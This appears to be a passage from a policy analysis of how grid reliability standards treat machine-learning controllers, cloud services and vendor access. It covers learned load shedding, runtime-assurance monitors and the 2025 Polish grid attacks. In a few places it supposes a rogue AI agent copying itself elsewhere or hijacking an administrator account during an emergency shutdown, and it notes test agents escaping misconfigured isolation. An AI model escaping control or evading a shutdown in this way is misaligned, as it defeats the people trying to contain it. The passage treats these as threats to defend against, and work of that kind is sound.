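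One existing standard, PRC-012, does address the quality of automatic decisions. It covers remedial action schemes, which grid companies use to detect dangerous conditions and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator when a particular line trips. The owner must submit the design to the reliability coordinator for review before the scheme enters service, and again if its logic changes. This review is the closest the grid standards come to the checks that functional safety requires, and it applies to any technology. The coordinator has four months to complete it, so an owner could hardly comply while retraining a controller every month and has good reason to stop retraining it.

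NERC defines these schemes as detecting "predetermined" conditions. A learned controller that works out for itself when to act may not fit this definition, because nobody determined the conditions in advance. Its owner could then claim that it needs no review, even though it is less predictable than a scheme that does fit. NERC could prevent this by removing "predetermined" from the definition.

### When a model is retrained

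Change control matters more for machine learning than for a relay, because retraining can alter what a model does without changing the name or version number of the program that runs it. Retraining changes only the file of numerical weights, the values that the model learned from data.

CIP-010 does not make clear whether a new file of weights counts as new software. A careful utility would say that it does and authorise each one, which means 52 authorisations a year for a model that the vendor retrains weekly. A model that learned continuously would change faster than anyone could approve it. A strict reading would therefore discourage learning in service, much as the functional-safety guidance does openly, even though CIP-010 does not mention AI. On a loose reading, the weights are just data, and the vendor can replace them without change control. *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post from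 the training company HSI, says that the CIP standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated systems in mind.

Even the strict reading leaves a larger gap, because the checks in CIP-010 concern cybersecurity. Before and after a change, the utility examines whether security controls such as passwords and network restrictions still work. If a retrained controller opened the right breaker in 97% of test cases, down from 99.5%, it would make six times as many wrong decisions and could still pass every security check.

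FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) has since approved 11 revised CIP standards, including new versions of CIP-005, CIP-010 and CIP-013. NERC had proposed them mainly for virtualization, in which several software-based computers share one physical machine. These computers can move between machines or disappear when not needed, so a fixed record of what runs where quickly goes out of date. The revised rules on system changes therefore go beyond comparing a system with a recorded baseline. NERC also told FERC that writing the standards around security objectives would let them adapt to newer technologies.

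These revisions partly support the technology-neutral view because they show that regulators can update general rules when technology changes, but the update was slow. NERC filed its proposal in July 2024. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the new versions take effect in 2028, although utilities may adopt them earlier. AI suppliers may release several generations of models in that time.

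According to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), the new versions will also require utilities to identify and classify virtual computers and the infrastructure they share, and will extend the rules on staff vetting and training to the people who administer that infrastructure. An AI tool that runs on a virtual machine next to the control software would be harder to overlook than it is now, but a tool built into a vendor's device might still go unnoticed.

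Such devices may also qualify for an exception. Until now, a utility whose equipment could not meet certain CIP requirements has had to justify an exception, plan to end it and get approval. NERC proposed that, for 15 requirements, utilities could decide for themselves that a system cannot comply and choose an equally effective alternative. Its example was a "black box" device with limited configuration options, which would describe many relays with a built-in model. FERC accepted the wording but objected to the lack of oversight. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria, require utilities to report each use and give the regulator an anonymized annual summary. Because FERC did not require approval in advance, an owner could install an opaque device, declare that it cannot perform a required security function and report this afterwards.

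### NERC's white paper and its support for AI

NERC addressed AI directly in a November 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarises. NERC surveyed and interviewed industry decision-makers and found that some were actively avoiding AI while others embraced it. Control rooms were already using AI, so NERC thought it unhelpful to debate whether they should, and wrote that the "'genie' cannot be put back in the bottle". The paper covers narrow AI, meaning tools that work only within the domain of their training. NERC gives the example of a solar forecaster, which could not reliably predict wind power, and also counts text-generating models as narrow.

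The paper covers cybersecurity, but much of the summary is about risks involving people. NERC observes that new technologies have often failed unexpectedly at first because their designers paid too little attention to how people and systems would work together. It considers such failures intolerable in real-time grid operation. It says operators must be able to question a tool's answers as well as run and maintain it, and utilities should not treat "humans as hazards" and try to design them out. NERC also warns that a tool that frees an operator's attention brings no benefit if the utility fills the time with extra tasks and distractions.

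These recommendations are sensible, but the paper presents them as questions for utilities to ask before they deploy a tool. The association's summary mentions no proposal for a new standard and no requirement that a person be able to override the AI or run the grid without it. A utility with poor answers could still install the tool if it complied with the ordinary standards. The paper therefore supports the technology-neutral view less than it may seem to. NERC evidently thinks that utilities need advice on how operators and AI work together, which is the area its binding rules cover least.

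In comments to the Department of Energy seven months earlier, NERC had supported the industry's use of new technologies. It suggested that AI might help with voltage and stability control, restoration after faults and the analysis of real-time data. AI could also adapt protection equipment settings so that people would no longer have to change them. Adaptive settings would bring AI into the layer that functional-safety engineers most want to keep simple. NERC described AI as a "known emerging risk" but did not ask for AI-specific rules.

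The list carries limited weight as a judgement on safety. NERC called it a preliminary view based on public information. In a footnote, it cited a 2016 slide presentation and said it had also reviewed some AI-generated material. NERC also argues for using AI partly because skilled workers are in short supply, and the tools would let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. That may keep a control room staffed in normal times, but it leaves fewer people able to work without the tools.

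### China's rule on separate zones

China's grid rules are also technology-neutral, but they regulate how information reaches the controls. Grid companies must divide their computers between a production control zone, which monitors and operates equipment, and a management information zone for business systems. Data may cross between the zones only through special one-way isolation devices.

Under this arrangement, a utility does not have to predict how quickly a forecasting or advisory tool could cause harm. If the tool runs in the management zone, it can receive readings but cannot log in to a substation. Any forecast the control room needs has to enter through a device for inbound data. CISA recommends a similar separation in the United States, while CIP-005 allows two-way traffic through a controlled point. The stricter barrier gives better protection but makes remote support and rapid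 updates harder.

Like the American rules, however, the Chinese rule does not keep AI out of the production zone or stop a dispatcher from acting on bad advice from a screen on the other side of the barrier.

### Changes that would keep the standards neutral

NERC could fix several of the weaknesses without writing a rule about AI. It could state that a tool meets the 15-minute test if operators rely on it for decisions within that time, whether or not it is connected to the controls. It could also require utilities to retest a controller's decisions after any change that might affect them, including new model weights. The first change would need a limit so that it didn't also cover weather websites and phone calls to colleagues. The second would also add work for owners of conventional controllers, although controllers that follow fixed rules are usually quick to retest.

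A standard that treats all software alike works less well for an order to switch off AI. To carry out the order, a utility needs to know which of its devices contain learned models and who supplied each model. The CIP standards require utilities to list equipment and software for security purposes, but as long as the type of software makes no legal difference, utilities have no duty to record it. A utility's inventory could therefore be complete and compliant without showing a dispatcher which devices to turn off.

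## The case that excluding AI costs reliability

Existing grid standards leave utilities free to use machine learning in control and protection. Some power engineers think utilities will need that freedom, because grids with many small, weather-dependent sources can change faster than people and fixed rules can handle. Such grids have less heavy spinning machinery to slow a fall in frequency, and power may flow through the same line one way at noon and the other way at night. *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, a paper by researchers at Google and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, links these changes to a growing risk of large outages. On this view, a ban on AI in protective functions would itself cause outages, because the older equipment left in place would miss real faults or cut off customers needlessly.

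*Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by the relaying committee (PSRC) of the engineering association IEEE, supports using more AI in protection but concedes that conventional schemes have "performed exceptionally well thus far". The dispute is about whether they will continue to do so as the grid changes.

### How engineers set a fixed scheme

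Engineers use models of the grid and their own experience to calculate in advance the current at which a simple relay should trip. They look for a setting that works in most of the conditions they expect.

Suppose a line normally carries up to 600 amperes (A), and a fault at its far end draws 3,000 A when large power stations are running. An engineer might set the relay to trip at 1,000 A. On a sunny day, much of the supply may come through inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid and limit their own current. The same fault might then draw only 800 A, and the relay would not trip. Lowering the threshold to 700 A would catch the fault, but the relay would also trip a healthy line that is carrying 850 A because its neighbour is out of service. No single threshold avoids both errors, because a healthy line can carry more current than the fault draws.

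Engineers use "dependability" to mean the ability to act on every real fault, and "security" (here unrelated to intruders) to mean the ability not to act when there is no fault. A missed fault can burn out equipment and spread, and a needless trip removes a line that the grid may need at that moment.

Some conventional relays can do better than this one, for example by comparing the current at the two ends of the line. The case for machine learning therefore depends on faults that these relays also handle badly. IEEE PSRC gives the example of faults that draw little current but leave high-frequency traces. Simple circuit models cannot relate these traces to the fault's location or severity.

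Emergency load shedding has a similar weakness. When voltage at a substation stays below a preset threshold, a relay disconnects some customers, and then more if the voltage does not recover. According to *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), engineers usually design these schemes for an imagined worst case or a few typical scenarios. Each relay also responds only to its own substation's voltage. *Scalable Voltage Control using Structure-Driven Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this lack of coordination causes unnecessary shedding, and that learned controllers have the same problem if each acts alone.

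### Learning to shed load in a simulated Texas

PNNL's HADREC project trained a controller to coordinate load shedding across a region. It used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. The training took place in simulation because practising on the real grid would have meant cutting power to customers.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems*, describe the largest test, which used an artificial model of the Texas grid with more than 3,000 connection points and a peak demand above 50,000 MW. Every tenth of a second, the AI controller received 468 voltage readings and could disconnect up to 20% of the original load at each of 258 points. It trained for about 110 hours on 14,000 combinations of a fault and a state of the grid. The team then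 tried it on 56,000 new combinations and compared it with conventional under-voltage relays.

On average, the learned controller shed 26% less load. In one simulated fault near Dallas, it disconnected about 1,300 MW and restored the voltage to the required level. The fixed relays disconnected more than 1,750 MW but did not restore the voltage to that level, because they acted at the wrong times and places.

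The abstract also states that the controller outperformed the fixed relays in 99.7% of the test scenarios, and the journal version, *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), repeats this. But in the detailed results, 99.74% is the figure for the training scenarios. The controller scored better in 94.1% of the 37,038 new scenarios that required shedding, and the fixed relays did at least as well in the other 2,170 or so. The controller also shed load in 48 of the 18,962 new scenarios that required none. If those scenarios were typical, it would cut off customers needlessly about once a year on a grid with 400 such faults a year.

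Huang and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs have no strict performance guarantee in unusual cases, so they kept the fixed relays as a backup, set to wait longer before acting. If the learned controller sheds too little load, the relays still shed load, but only after customers and equipment have been exposed to low voltage for longer. The relays cannot correct the controller if it sheds too much.

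Coordination also requires a communications network. A fixed relay can measure the voltage and disconnect load at its own substation without any outside signal, whereas the learned controller depends on readings and commands sent across a region during an emergency. An intruder or a failed link could therefore disrupt the controller in ways that would not affect the relay.

PNNL also tested its method on models and data from PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States. The project's final report, *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), says the method improved on current industry practice by about 20% in response time and 70% in the amount of generation tripped. The data included about 1,000 snapshots of the operating grid, but the report describes no trial in which the controller operated PacifiCorp's equipment.

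### Learned relays and their false trips

A relay has much less time than a load-shedding scheme, since it must detect a fault and trip a breaker within a few hundredths of a second. In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026), Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues tested three machine-learning fault detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV line. Every 2.5 milliseconds, each detector checked the latest 20 milliseconds of data for a fault. The researchers tuned all three to give a false signal in at most one in 1,000 checks of fault-free data, then counted how often each missed a fault that had fully developed.

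| Detector | Missed judgements during a developed fault | Median time to first detection | Faults followed by at least one false signal after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.007% | 1.3 ms | 11.3% |
| Neural network | 0.008% | 1.5 ms | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression, a simpler model | 1.99% | 1.8 ms | 16.8% |

All three scored above 0.999 on a common accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect, but the simplest missed about 280 times as often as the best. A regulator who accepted that score as evidence could approve a bad relay.

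The last column shows false trips. Even the best detector gave at least one false signal after about one fault in nine, usually because the line's voltages and currents had not yet settled. Only about one judgement in 700 was a false signal, but a detector makes several hundred judgements around each fault. A designer could require four positive judgements in a row before tripping, which would add 7.5 milliseconds and probably remove many false signals, though the researchers did not test this.

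Their data also contained no harmless disturbances that a detector could mistake for a fault, such as the surge from switching on a transformer, so the test cannot show how often the detectors would trip needlessly in service. The researchers included a basic detector of unbalanced currents, which missed 38% of the judgements, but they caution that it does not represent a properly coordinated conventional relay. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the learned detectors would outperform the relays utilities use now.

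Other studies have the same limitation. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 studies, mostly from 2020 to 2024. Learned models often achieved high accuracy on simulated data, but researchers had rarely validated them under real conditions. IEEE PSRC found two practical applications in use but judged widespread deployment to be at a very early stage. Its engineers oppose replacing proven methods without a clear justification. They ask why a learned relay would do better than the old one if it uses the same measurements, and why anyone should trust it if it uses patterns with no visible connection to the physics.

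Grid operators who favour AI are cautious too. ERCOT listed two machine-learning tools that it was using in August 2025, neither of which trips breakers. One forecasts battery charge and large flexible loads, and the other detects anomalies in market prices.

### Learned controllers in working plants

Chemical companies have gone further and let machine-learning software operate real valves. In January and February 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR used a reinforcement-learning controller to run a distillation column for 35 days. The column separated two substances with similar boiling points. Staff had previously set the valves by hand because rain or snow could upset the process too quickly for conventional control.

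According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design. Before letting it control the column, engineers compared its choices with past operating data, then with live data, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. The existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place, and the plant's control system continued to work with separate emergency shutoff devices. Staff also had a plan for an AI malfunction. The companies report that the column needed monitoring but essentially no intervention, and that all the product met its specifications.

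The trial resumed after maintenance and continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems and 40% less steam use than under manual control. The plant then adopted the controller permanently. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several such controllers were working at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports initial results that included 10 to 15% less steam and amine (a chemical that removes acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. That installation also relies on the plant's existing safety functions.

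These are the companies' own figures, and Yokogawa sells the controller. They are still better evidence that learned control can work well day after day than a simulation is. But the benefits are in efficiency and workload, and the AI did not replace the emergency shutoff. A rule that excluded AI only from protective functions would have permitted both installations.

### Letting simple logic overrule the model

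The chemical plants used a basic form of runtime assurance, also called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the process while conditions are safe, and a simple monitor switches control to a simple, verified controller before the complex one can cause harm. As with a separate safety system, engineers need to verify only the simple parts.

The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. The designer sets the switching level by the same rule as the waterworks' fallback threshold, but adds the time between the monitor's checks and assumes the fastest change that any command could cause, because nobody can predict what the learned controller will do. Suppose the liquid in a column must stay below 90% of the vessel's height. The worst valve command could raise it by two percentage points a minute, the monitor checks every half minute, and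 the simple controller needs four minutes to stop a rise. The monitor must then switch at 90 − 2 × (0.5 + 4), or 81%. A second rule should delay the learned controller's return until the level has fallen well below 81%, or control could pass back and forth every minute.

The margin reduces performance. If the column used the least steam at a level of 85%, the learned controller could not operate there. If each point below 85% required an extra 1% of steam, staying at 81% would use about 4% more. A simple controller that recovered in a minute and a half would allow a switching level of 86%, and the extra steam would not be needed. An owner can therefore get more out of the AI by improving the equipment that takes over from it.

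This arrangement suits a vessel better than a grid. An engineer can calculate the levels from which a vessel will recover, but the condition of a grid depends on thousands of voltages and on what every generator does next. A relay has no time to try one controller and then another. Needless load shedding does harm as soon as customers lose power. Simple logic could cap how much load the model may disconnect, but the cap might stop it from shedding enough in an extreme emergency.

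HADREC's researchers have also tried to build safety into the training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020) states that most existing reinforcement-learning methods usually cannot guarantee safety. Its method makes the required voltage recovery a constraint on what the controller learns, and the researchers demonstrated it on a small test grid. A controller trained this way should violate the constraint less often, but it would still need an independent monitor to catch violations.

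### How rare would a shared failure have to be?

An invented example shows what a decision to allow learned load shedding would depend on. Suppose emergency load shedding costs a region's customers $40 million a year, and a learned controller reduces that by 26%, the reduction in shed load found in the simulated Texas grid. It would save $10.4 million a year. Suppose also that a flaw in the model could make it act wrongly everywhere at once and cause a $10 billion blackout. On average cost, the controller is worth having if

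yearly saving > added yearly probability of the blackout × cost of the blackout

The break-even probability is $10.4 million ÷ $10 billion, or 0.00104 a year, so the controller pays for itself only if it causes such a blackout less often than about once every 960 years.

| Added blackouts caused by the controller | Average yearly loss | Net yearly effect |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 years | $1 million | $9.4 million gained |
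| One in 1,000 years | $10 million | $0.4 million gained |
| One in 100 years | $100 million | $89.6 million lost |

Better data on ordinary outages would not settle the matter. Doubling the saving would move the break-even rate only to once in 480 years, while reasonable guesses about how often the rare failure happens could differ by a factor of 100.

Supporters of AI can answer that fixed schemes also fail in rare events. If the learned controller prevented one $10 billion blackout every 500 years, that would be worth $20 million a year, about twice the ordinary saving. The break-even rate would then be about once in 330 years. The answer is fair, but it depends on another rare-event figure that nobody has measured.

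A monitor with authority over the model would help more. Suppose it reduced the original saving by a quarter but stopped nine out of ten failures. The owner could then accept a model that failed about once in 128 years, but would also need evidence that the monitor stops that many failures.

Operating experience accumulates slowly. If equipment runs for a time *T* without a failure, statisticians can rule out only failure rates above about 3 ÷ *T* with 95% confidence. The 35-day trial rules out dangerous failures more frequent than about one every 12 days, and a year without problems rules out more than three a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 960 years would take about 2,900 years of failure-free operation. A hundred regions could provide that in 29 years, but only if nobody changed the model and the regions' failures were independent, which is unlikely if they share one model.

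Simulation can supply many more cases, but only of events that its builders have represented. Huang and colleagues trained and tested with the same model of how the grid's equipment behaves, so an error in that model would not have shown up in any of the 56,000 scenarios. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, a PNNL report by Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), lists the lack of realistic data on rare and adverse grid conditions as one of the main obstacles to using AI. It concludes that AI can assist operators but cannot replace existing real-time applications, and that staff must be able to take manual control if a tool fails.

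### Which functions gain, and which a shutdown needs

The potential benefits of AI differ greatly between functions, and so does their importance to an emergency shutdown.

| Function | Evidence of a gain from AI | Role in an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Running a complex chemical process | Live operation, reported by the companies | None, but staff must be able to run or stop the process without it |
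| Detecting faults that draw little current | Engineers expect one; field evidence is scarce | Little |
| Choosing where to shed load | Large gains in simulation | Needed only if the shutdown leaves the grid short of power |
| Rebalancing the grid after a large site disconnects | Plausible, but HADREC's load-shedding tests did not cover it | Often essential |
| Opening a breaker on command and keeping it open | None apparent | Essential |

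The simulated gains are clearest for load shedding, which counters falling voltage and frequency. Disconnecting a data centre tends to make both rise, as happened in Virginia in July 2026, and shedding more load would make that worse. Conventional automation can do part of the rebalancing. Investigators of the Iberian blackout recommended it after manual switching proved too slow.

A learned controller might still rebalance the grid faster after the sudden loss of several thousand megawatts. In a planned shutdown, though, the dispatcher can choose the order and timing. The dispatcher could disconnect 3,800 MW in ten steps of 380 MW, for example, so that generators could adjust between steps. A staged shutdown would also give a rogue agent more time to copy itself elsewhere, so officials might have to accept a larger disturbance to finish sooner.

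A ban that covered only the stop command and the logic that keeps the breaker open would therefore lose almost none of the benefits researchers have measured. Extending the ban to every protective function would rule out machine learning for load shedding and fault detection, where it may become more valuable as grids change. Owners could keep much of that benefit by using machine learning offline to find better settings, which engineers would check before loading them into ordinary relays.

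## Whether control paths stay independent when vendors and clouds run them

A utility can discover in an emergency that another company operates its controls, even if it has kept machine-learning software out of its relays, trained its staff to override other AI and planned to cut its network links. This often happens without a deliberate decision. Each time the utility renews a software contract, replaces a worn-out device or lets a supplier log in to fix a fault, a little more of the control path moves to a computer that someone else runs.

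### How control moves outside

Utilities are moving supervisory software to the cloud, onto computers that they rent from a provider and reach over a network. Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*, reports that some smaller companies already run their generators from cloud-based control centres. (He works for ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance with NERC's standards.) Some of these companies are growing past 1,500 MW, the point at which NERC's cybersecurity rules treat their control centres as medium-impact. A control centre that had little effect on the region when it moved to the cloud can therefore become important to it without any change in technology.

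Other dependencies are less obvious. The company that maintains a turbine keeps a remote connection to it. Licensed software may check with the vendor's server before it starts. Multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, increasingly runs as a cloud service. CISA has warned that some devices with built-in AI need an internet connection.

A utility that wants to avoid depending on outside services may run out of alternatives. In *The emerging risk of NOT using cloud services*, Holmquest and Folkerth expect vendors to reduce or end support for on-site products, including security patches. Some utilities have already found that important new features come only in the cloud version. Utilities may eventually have to choose between relying on a cloud service and running software with known flaws.

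Owners can also misapply the rules. According to Energy Central, auditors have found potential violations of NERC's standards in cloud services that utilities were already using, including one that controlled physical access. If doors controlled this way keep no local record of who may enter, a network failure could lock out a crew sent to open a breaker by hand.

### A manual override that needs seven outside services

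Suppose a small utility rents its supervisory software as a cloud service, and its dispatcher receives a valid order to disconnect a data centre. The utility describes the disconnect command as manual because a person gives it.

| What the dispatcher does | Outside service needed | If that service fails |
|---|---|---|
| Connects a computer | Internet carrier | The control room is cut off |
| Opens the login page | Domain name system (DNS), which turns names into network addresses | The software runs but nobody can find it |
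| Enters a password | Identity provider | Nothing confirms a correct password |
| Confirms the login on a phone | Authentication service and mobile network | The login stalls |
| Starts the control software | Vendor's licence server | The software may refuse to start |
| Clicks to open the breaker | Cloud provider's servers and database | The command never leaves |
| Waits for the substation to respond | Carrier or private network | The breaker stays closed |

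If each of the seven services works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all seven work at once about 99.3% of the time (0.999⁷). The override is then unavailable for about 61 hours a year, although each service is down for only about nine. The number of services may be higher. NERC's *Security Guideline Cloud Computing* notes that a utility may think it is dealing with one software vendor when three companies provide different layers of the product.

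Folkerth (2022) notes in *CIP in the Cloud* that major cloud providers use the public internet, where messages can arrive late or not at all. He adds that access from any device anywhere in the world is convenient in an office but can be a serious problem for OT.

Recent outages have affected several of the services in the table. On 20 October 2025, a DNS error at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Northern Virginia started a 15-hour outage. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *The Vulnerabilities of Connection* notes that major carmakers run production systems on AWS, so industry was exposed. But there is little evidence that anyone lost control of physical equipment, and the best-known failures were consumer services such as Zoom and Venmo. In Network World, Singal describes an outage of more than ten hours at Microsoft's Azure cloud that affected identity services. Adding capacity did not clear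 the backlog of repeated requests, so Microsoft had to take traffic off the failed service to repair it.

A private connection to a cloud still depends on the cloud provider. Microsoft's *Azure status history* records almost six hours of faults in several networking services from 30 September to 1 October 2026. Some gateways that customers use for private links to Azure temporarily lost their connections.

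Chance outages on this scale might be tolerable, but an AI emergency could itself disable one of the services. Officials might order the shutdown of a data centre in Northern Virginia that also hosts the dispatcher's login, or a rogue agent might have taken over an administrator's account. If one emergency in five disabled at least one of the seven services, the override would fail in about 21% of emergencies (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.007). If the utility added a hand switch at the substation that worked 99% of the time and needed none of these services, both routes would fail in only about 0.2% of emergencies, provided someone could reach the switch in time.

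### The disputed inverter shutdown of 2024

Many home solar inverters connect to a platform run by the manufacturer. In November 2024, some owners in the United States reported that their inverters had stopped working. A statement by EG4 Electronics (2024), a rival inverter maker, referred to "unauthorized disabling" and messages on the devices that mentioned exclusivity agreements. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* dates the shutdown to 15 November and attributes it to Deye, the Chinese manufacturer whose technology is also in inverters sold by the American brand Sol-Ark.

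Deye disputes this. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed a pop-up message and that it had not remotely controlled or affected them. It also said its contracts forbid distributors to sell models in the United States that lack American safety certification. The two companies agree that a message appeared but on little else, and there appears to be no reliable count of the affected inverters.

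According to the Rossmann Group wiki, which documents consumer complaints, Deye disabled inverters that were connected to the internet. If so, an owner who had disconnected the inverter from the internet beforehand would have kept power. Disconnecting would not help against a lock already in the inverter's software, which could be triggered by a date or location without receiving a command. An operator that wants to run in isolation therefore needs to test the equipment offline for some time.

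Switching off a few homes would not threaten a grid, but the platforms that manage their inverters serve many more. *60 Hurts per Second*, by Bitdefender, which sells security products, describes flaws in the management platforms of Deye and Solarman. These platforms coordinate about 195 GW of solar power, roughly a fifth of the world's solar output, and the flaws could have let an attacker change inverter settings. The 195 GW is spread over many countries, so no single grid could lose it all, but about 2% of it would equal the 3,800 MW of data-centre demand that suddenly left PJM's network in July 2026. Homeowners can do little about this because, as DIVD's *Dutch energy sector, we have a cloud problem* notes, they have little leverage over vendors.

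### Poland, December 2025

The best-documented case is an attack on Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather. It involved neither a manufacturer's decision nor a public cloud. The attackers struck at least 30 farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity response teams. They entered through firewalls that accepted logins from the internet without a second proof of identity. They then used default passwords to load corrupted software into the terminal units that carry commands from the regional grid operators, which made the units restart endlessly. In two cases they also deleted files from protection relays, which shut down and could not restart.

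The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating and the Polish grid stayed stable. That was good for customers, but it would be bad in an emergency shutdown, because someone would have to drive to substations that normally have no staff to stop the equipment.

The attackers had automated at least part of the work. Their tools damaged devices in order of network address and, after a failed attempt, skipped the remaining devices in that part of the network. A capable AI agent would probably have kept trying. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the attackers to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security firms ESET and Dragos blamed a different group.

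The same attackers also hit a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs how they got in. The plant's own firewall withstood their attempts to log in. But a controller at the plant communicated with the regional grid operator over a private mobile network that the operator managed, and the network's settings let any device on it contact any other. After taking over a router at a wind farm, the attackers could reach the plant's controller, which still had its default password, and through it the plant's OT.

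The attackers explored for a week, then switched several of the plant's controllers to "stop" and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water-treatment system shut down. Staff first suspected that maintenance contractors had made a mistake. At about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of the programs. No customer lost heat or electricity. The plant recovered quickly because its staff held those copies themselves and could reach the equipment.

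For security, the grid operator required a simple serial connection between its own systems and a farm's terminal unit, and the wind farm complied. But nobody had set requirements for the router's administration page, through which the attackers entered the private network. The serial rule protected the grid operator from the farms but didn't protect the other sites on the network from one another.

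CERT Polska found that such open settings were common in Poland, and believes they are widespread elsewhere. It recommends blocking direct contact between devices. If a plant cannot check the security of a network that someone else runs, it should trust that network no more than the internet. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached outside systems because their isolation was misconfigured, so an operator shouldn't rely on a software barrier alone to keep an agent away from a breaker.

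### The case for the cloud

The Polish farms are also a good argument for letting specialists run more of the equipment. Their owners had kept the controls on site and left default passwords in place, and some of the firewalls had known flaws that went unpatched for long periods. A competent cloud provider would be less likely to make these mistakes.

Small utilities struggle to do this work themselves. Watching a network around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time jobs at 1,800 hours each. A rural cooperative with 30 employees could hardly spare five people. Holmquest and Folkerth argue that cloud services can ease staff shortages and reduce the cost of equipment and support.

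Better monitoring can also stop an attack. At the larger of the two Polish heat-and-power plants, which serves nearly half a million customers, security software detected and blocked the program meant to erase the plant's data. Folkerth says on-site versions of such software are becoming less capable and more expensive than cloud versions. Staff from the power company Invenergy and the grid operator MISO made a similar complaint in talks that Energy Central summarises. NERC's rules in effect confine important control centres to older antivirus products, while less important sites can use better tools in the cloud.

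NRECA, the association of US electric cooperatives, said in *Co-ops Not Ready to Use Cloud for Electric Grid Operations* that its members were not ready to use the cloud for real-time operations. It supports rules that permit cloud use, as long as utilities can also comply with those rules without the cloud.

Redundancy is harder to judge, because a utility can gain from a change that makes its region less safe. Suppose 100 utilities run their own servers, each of which is down 1% of the time, and all of them move to one provider that is down 0.1% of the time. Each utility's server downtime falls by 90%. But 100 separate servers would almost never fail together by chance, whereas the shared provider's outages would leave all 100 utilities without servers at the same time, for nearly nine hours a year.

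The consultant Tom Alrich concedes this danger, although he has worked to open NERC's standards to the cloud. In *What lessons can the NERC community learn from the AWS outages?*, he imagines many power producers losing the ability to monitor the grid at the same time because they share a monitoring service. He would allow cloud monitoring in control centres but keep the cloud out of substations and fossil-fuel power stations. An individual utility has little reason to consider the regional risk when it picks a provider, which is a strong argument for a rule.

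Most of the cloud's security benefits come from monitoring and analysis, which can use data the plant sends out through the push-based designs CISA prefers. Patches have to enter the plant, but staff can test and load them on site. A utility can therefore have these benefits without making the provider's login the only way to open a breaker.

### NERC's unfinished cloud rules

NERC's current standards keep important grid controls out of the cloud almost by accident. NERC's *BES Operations Cloud Informational Filing* says the standards "do not expressly prohibit" running grid operations there. But they require utilities to protect particular devices behind a network boundary, and such rules are hard to apply to services that run on a provider's shared machines. Alrich calculates that a provider would have to supply evidence of compliance with more than 100 requirements and their parts, and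 thinks no provider is likely to agree to that.

NERC is therefore drafting a parallel set of standards, known as the 100-series, after its team spent much of 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing ones. A utility could choose between the old and new rules for each system, but would have to use the new ones for any system with a cloud component. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) explains that the draft keeps the 15-minute test and applies it to services wherever they run. Each utility would write a security plan that divides responsibilities between itself and its provider.

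Comments on the first drafts closed on 21 August 2026. No standard in the series had been adopted by then, and HSI expected formal voting later in the year. Alrich predicted in late 2025 that new cloud rules would take effect well after 2031, but NERC has since given the project high priority.

HSI's summary mentions no duty to keep a control that works when the cloud fails. Alrich sees no good way to write a requirement on outages, short of banning the cloud, because neither NERC nor FERC can choose a utility's provider or dictate the terms of its contract. But a rule can require a backup without that power. EOP-008 already makes grid operators keep independent backup facilities, whatever contracts they have signed. A similar rule could require a utility to be able to open specified breakers, and keep them open, with every outside service disconnected. Unlike EOP-008, it would have to cover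 companies that only run generators, because they include the small companies whose control centres are already in the cloud.

### Foreign access and contracts for local operation

Some governments focus on who is at the other end of the connection. Lithuania has passed a law limiting foreign remote access to energy equipment. The US communications regulator, the FCC, has added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. According to SunSpec Alliance's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance*, an inverter generally counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and domestic components make up 65% of its component cost, rising to 75% in 2029.

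These measures respond to a concentrated market. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, supplied more than half of the world's inverters in 2023, according to PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe*. The article also covers a Reuters report that undisclosed devices were found inside Chinese inverters. Reuters' sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many products contained the devices, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

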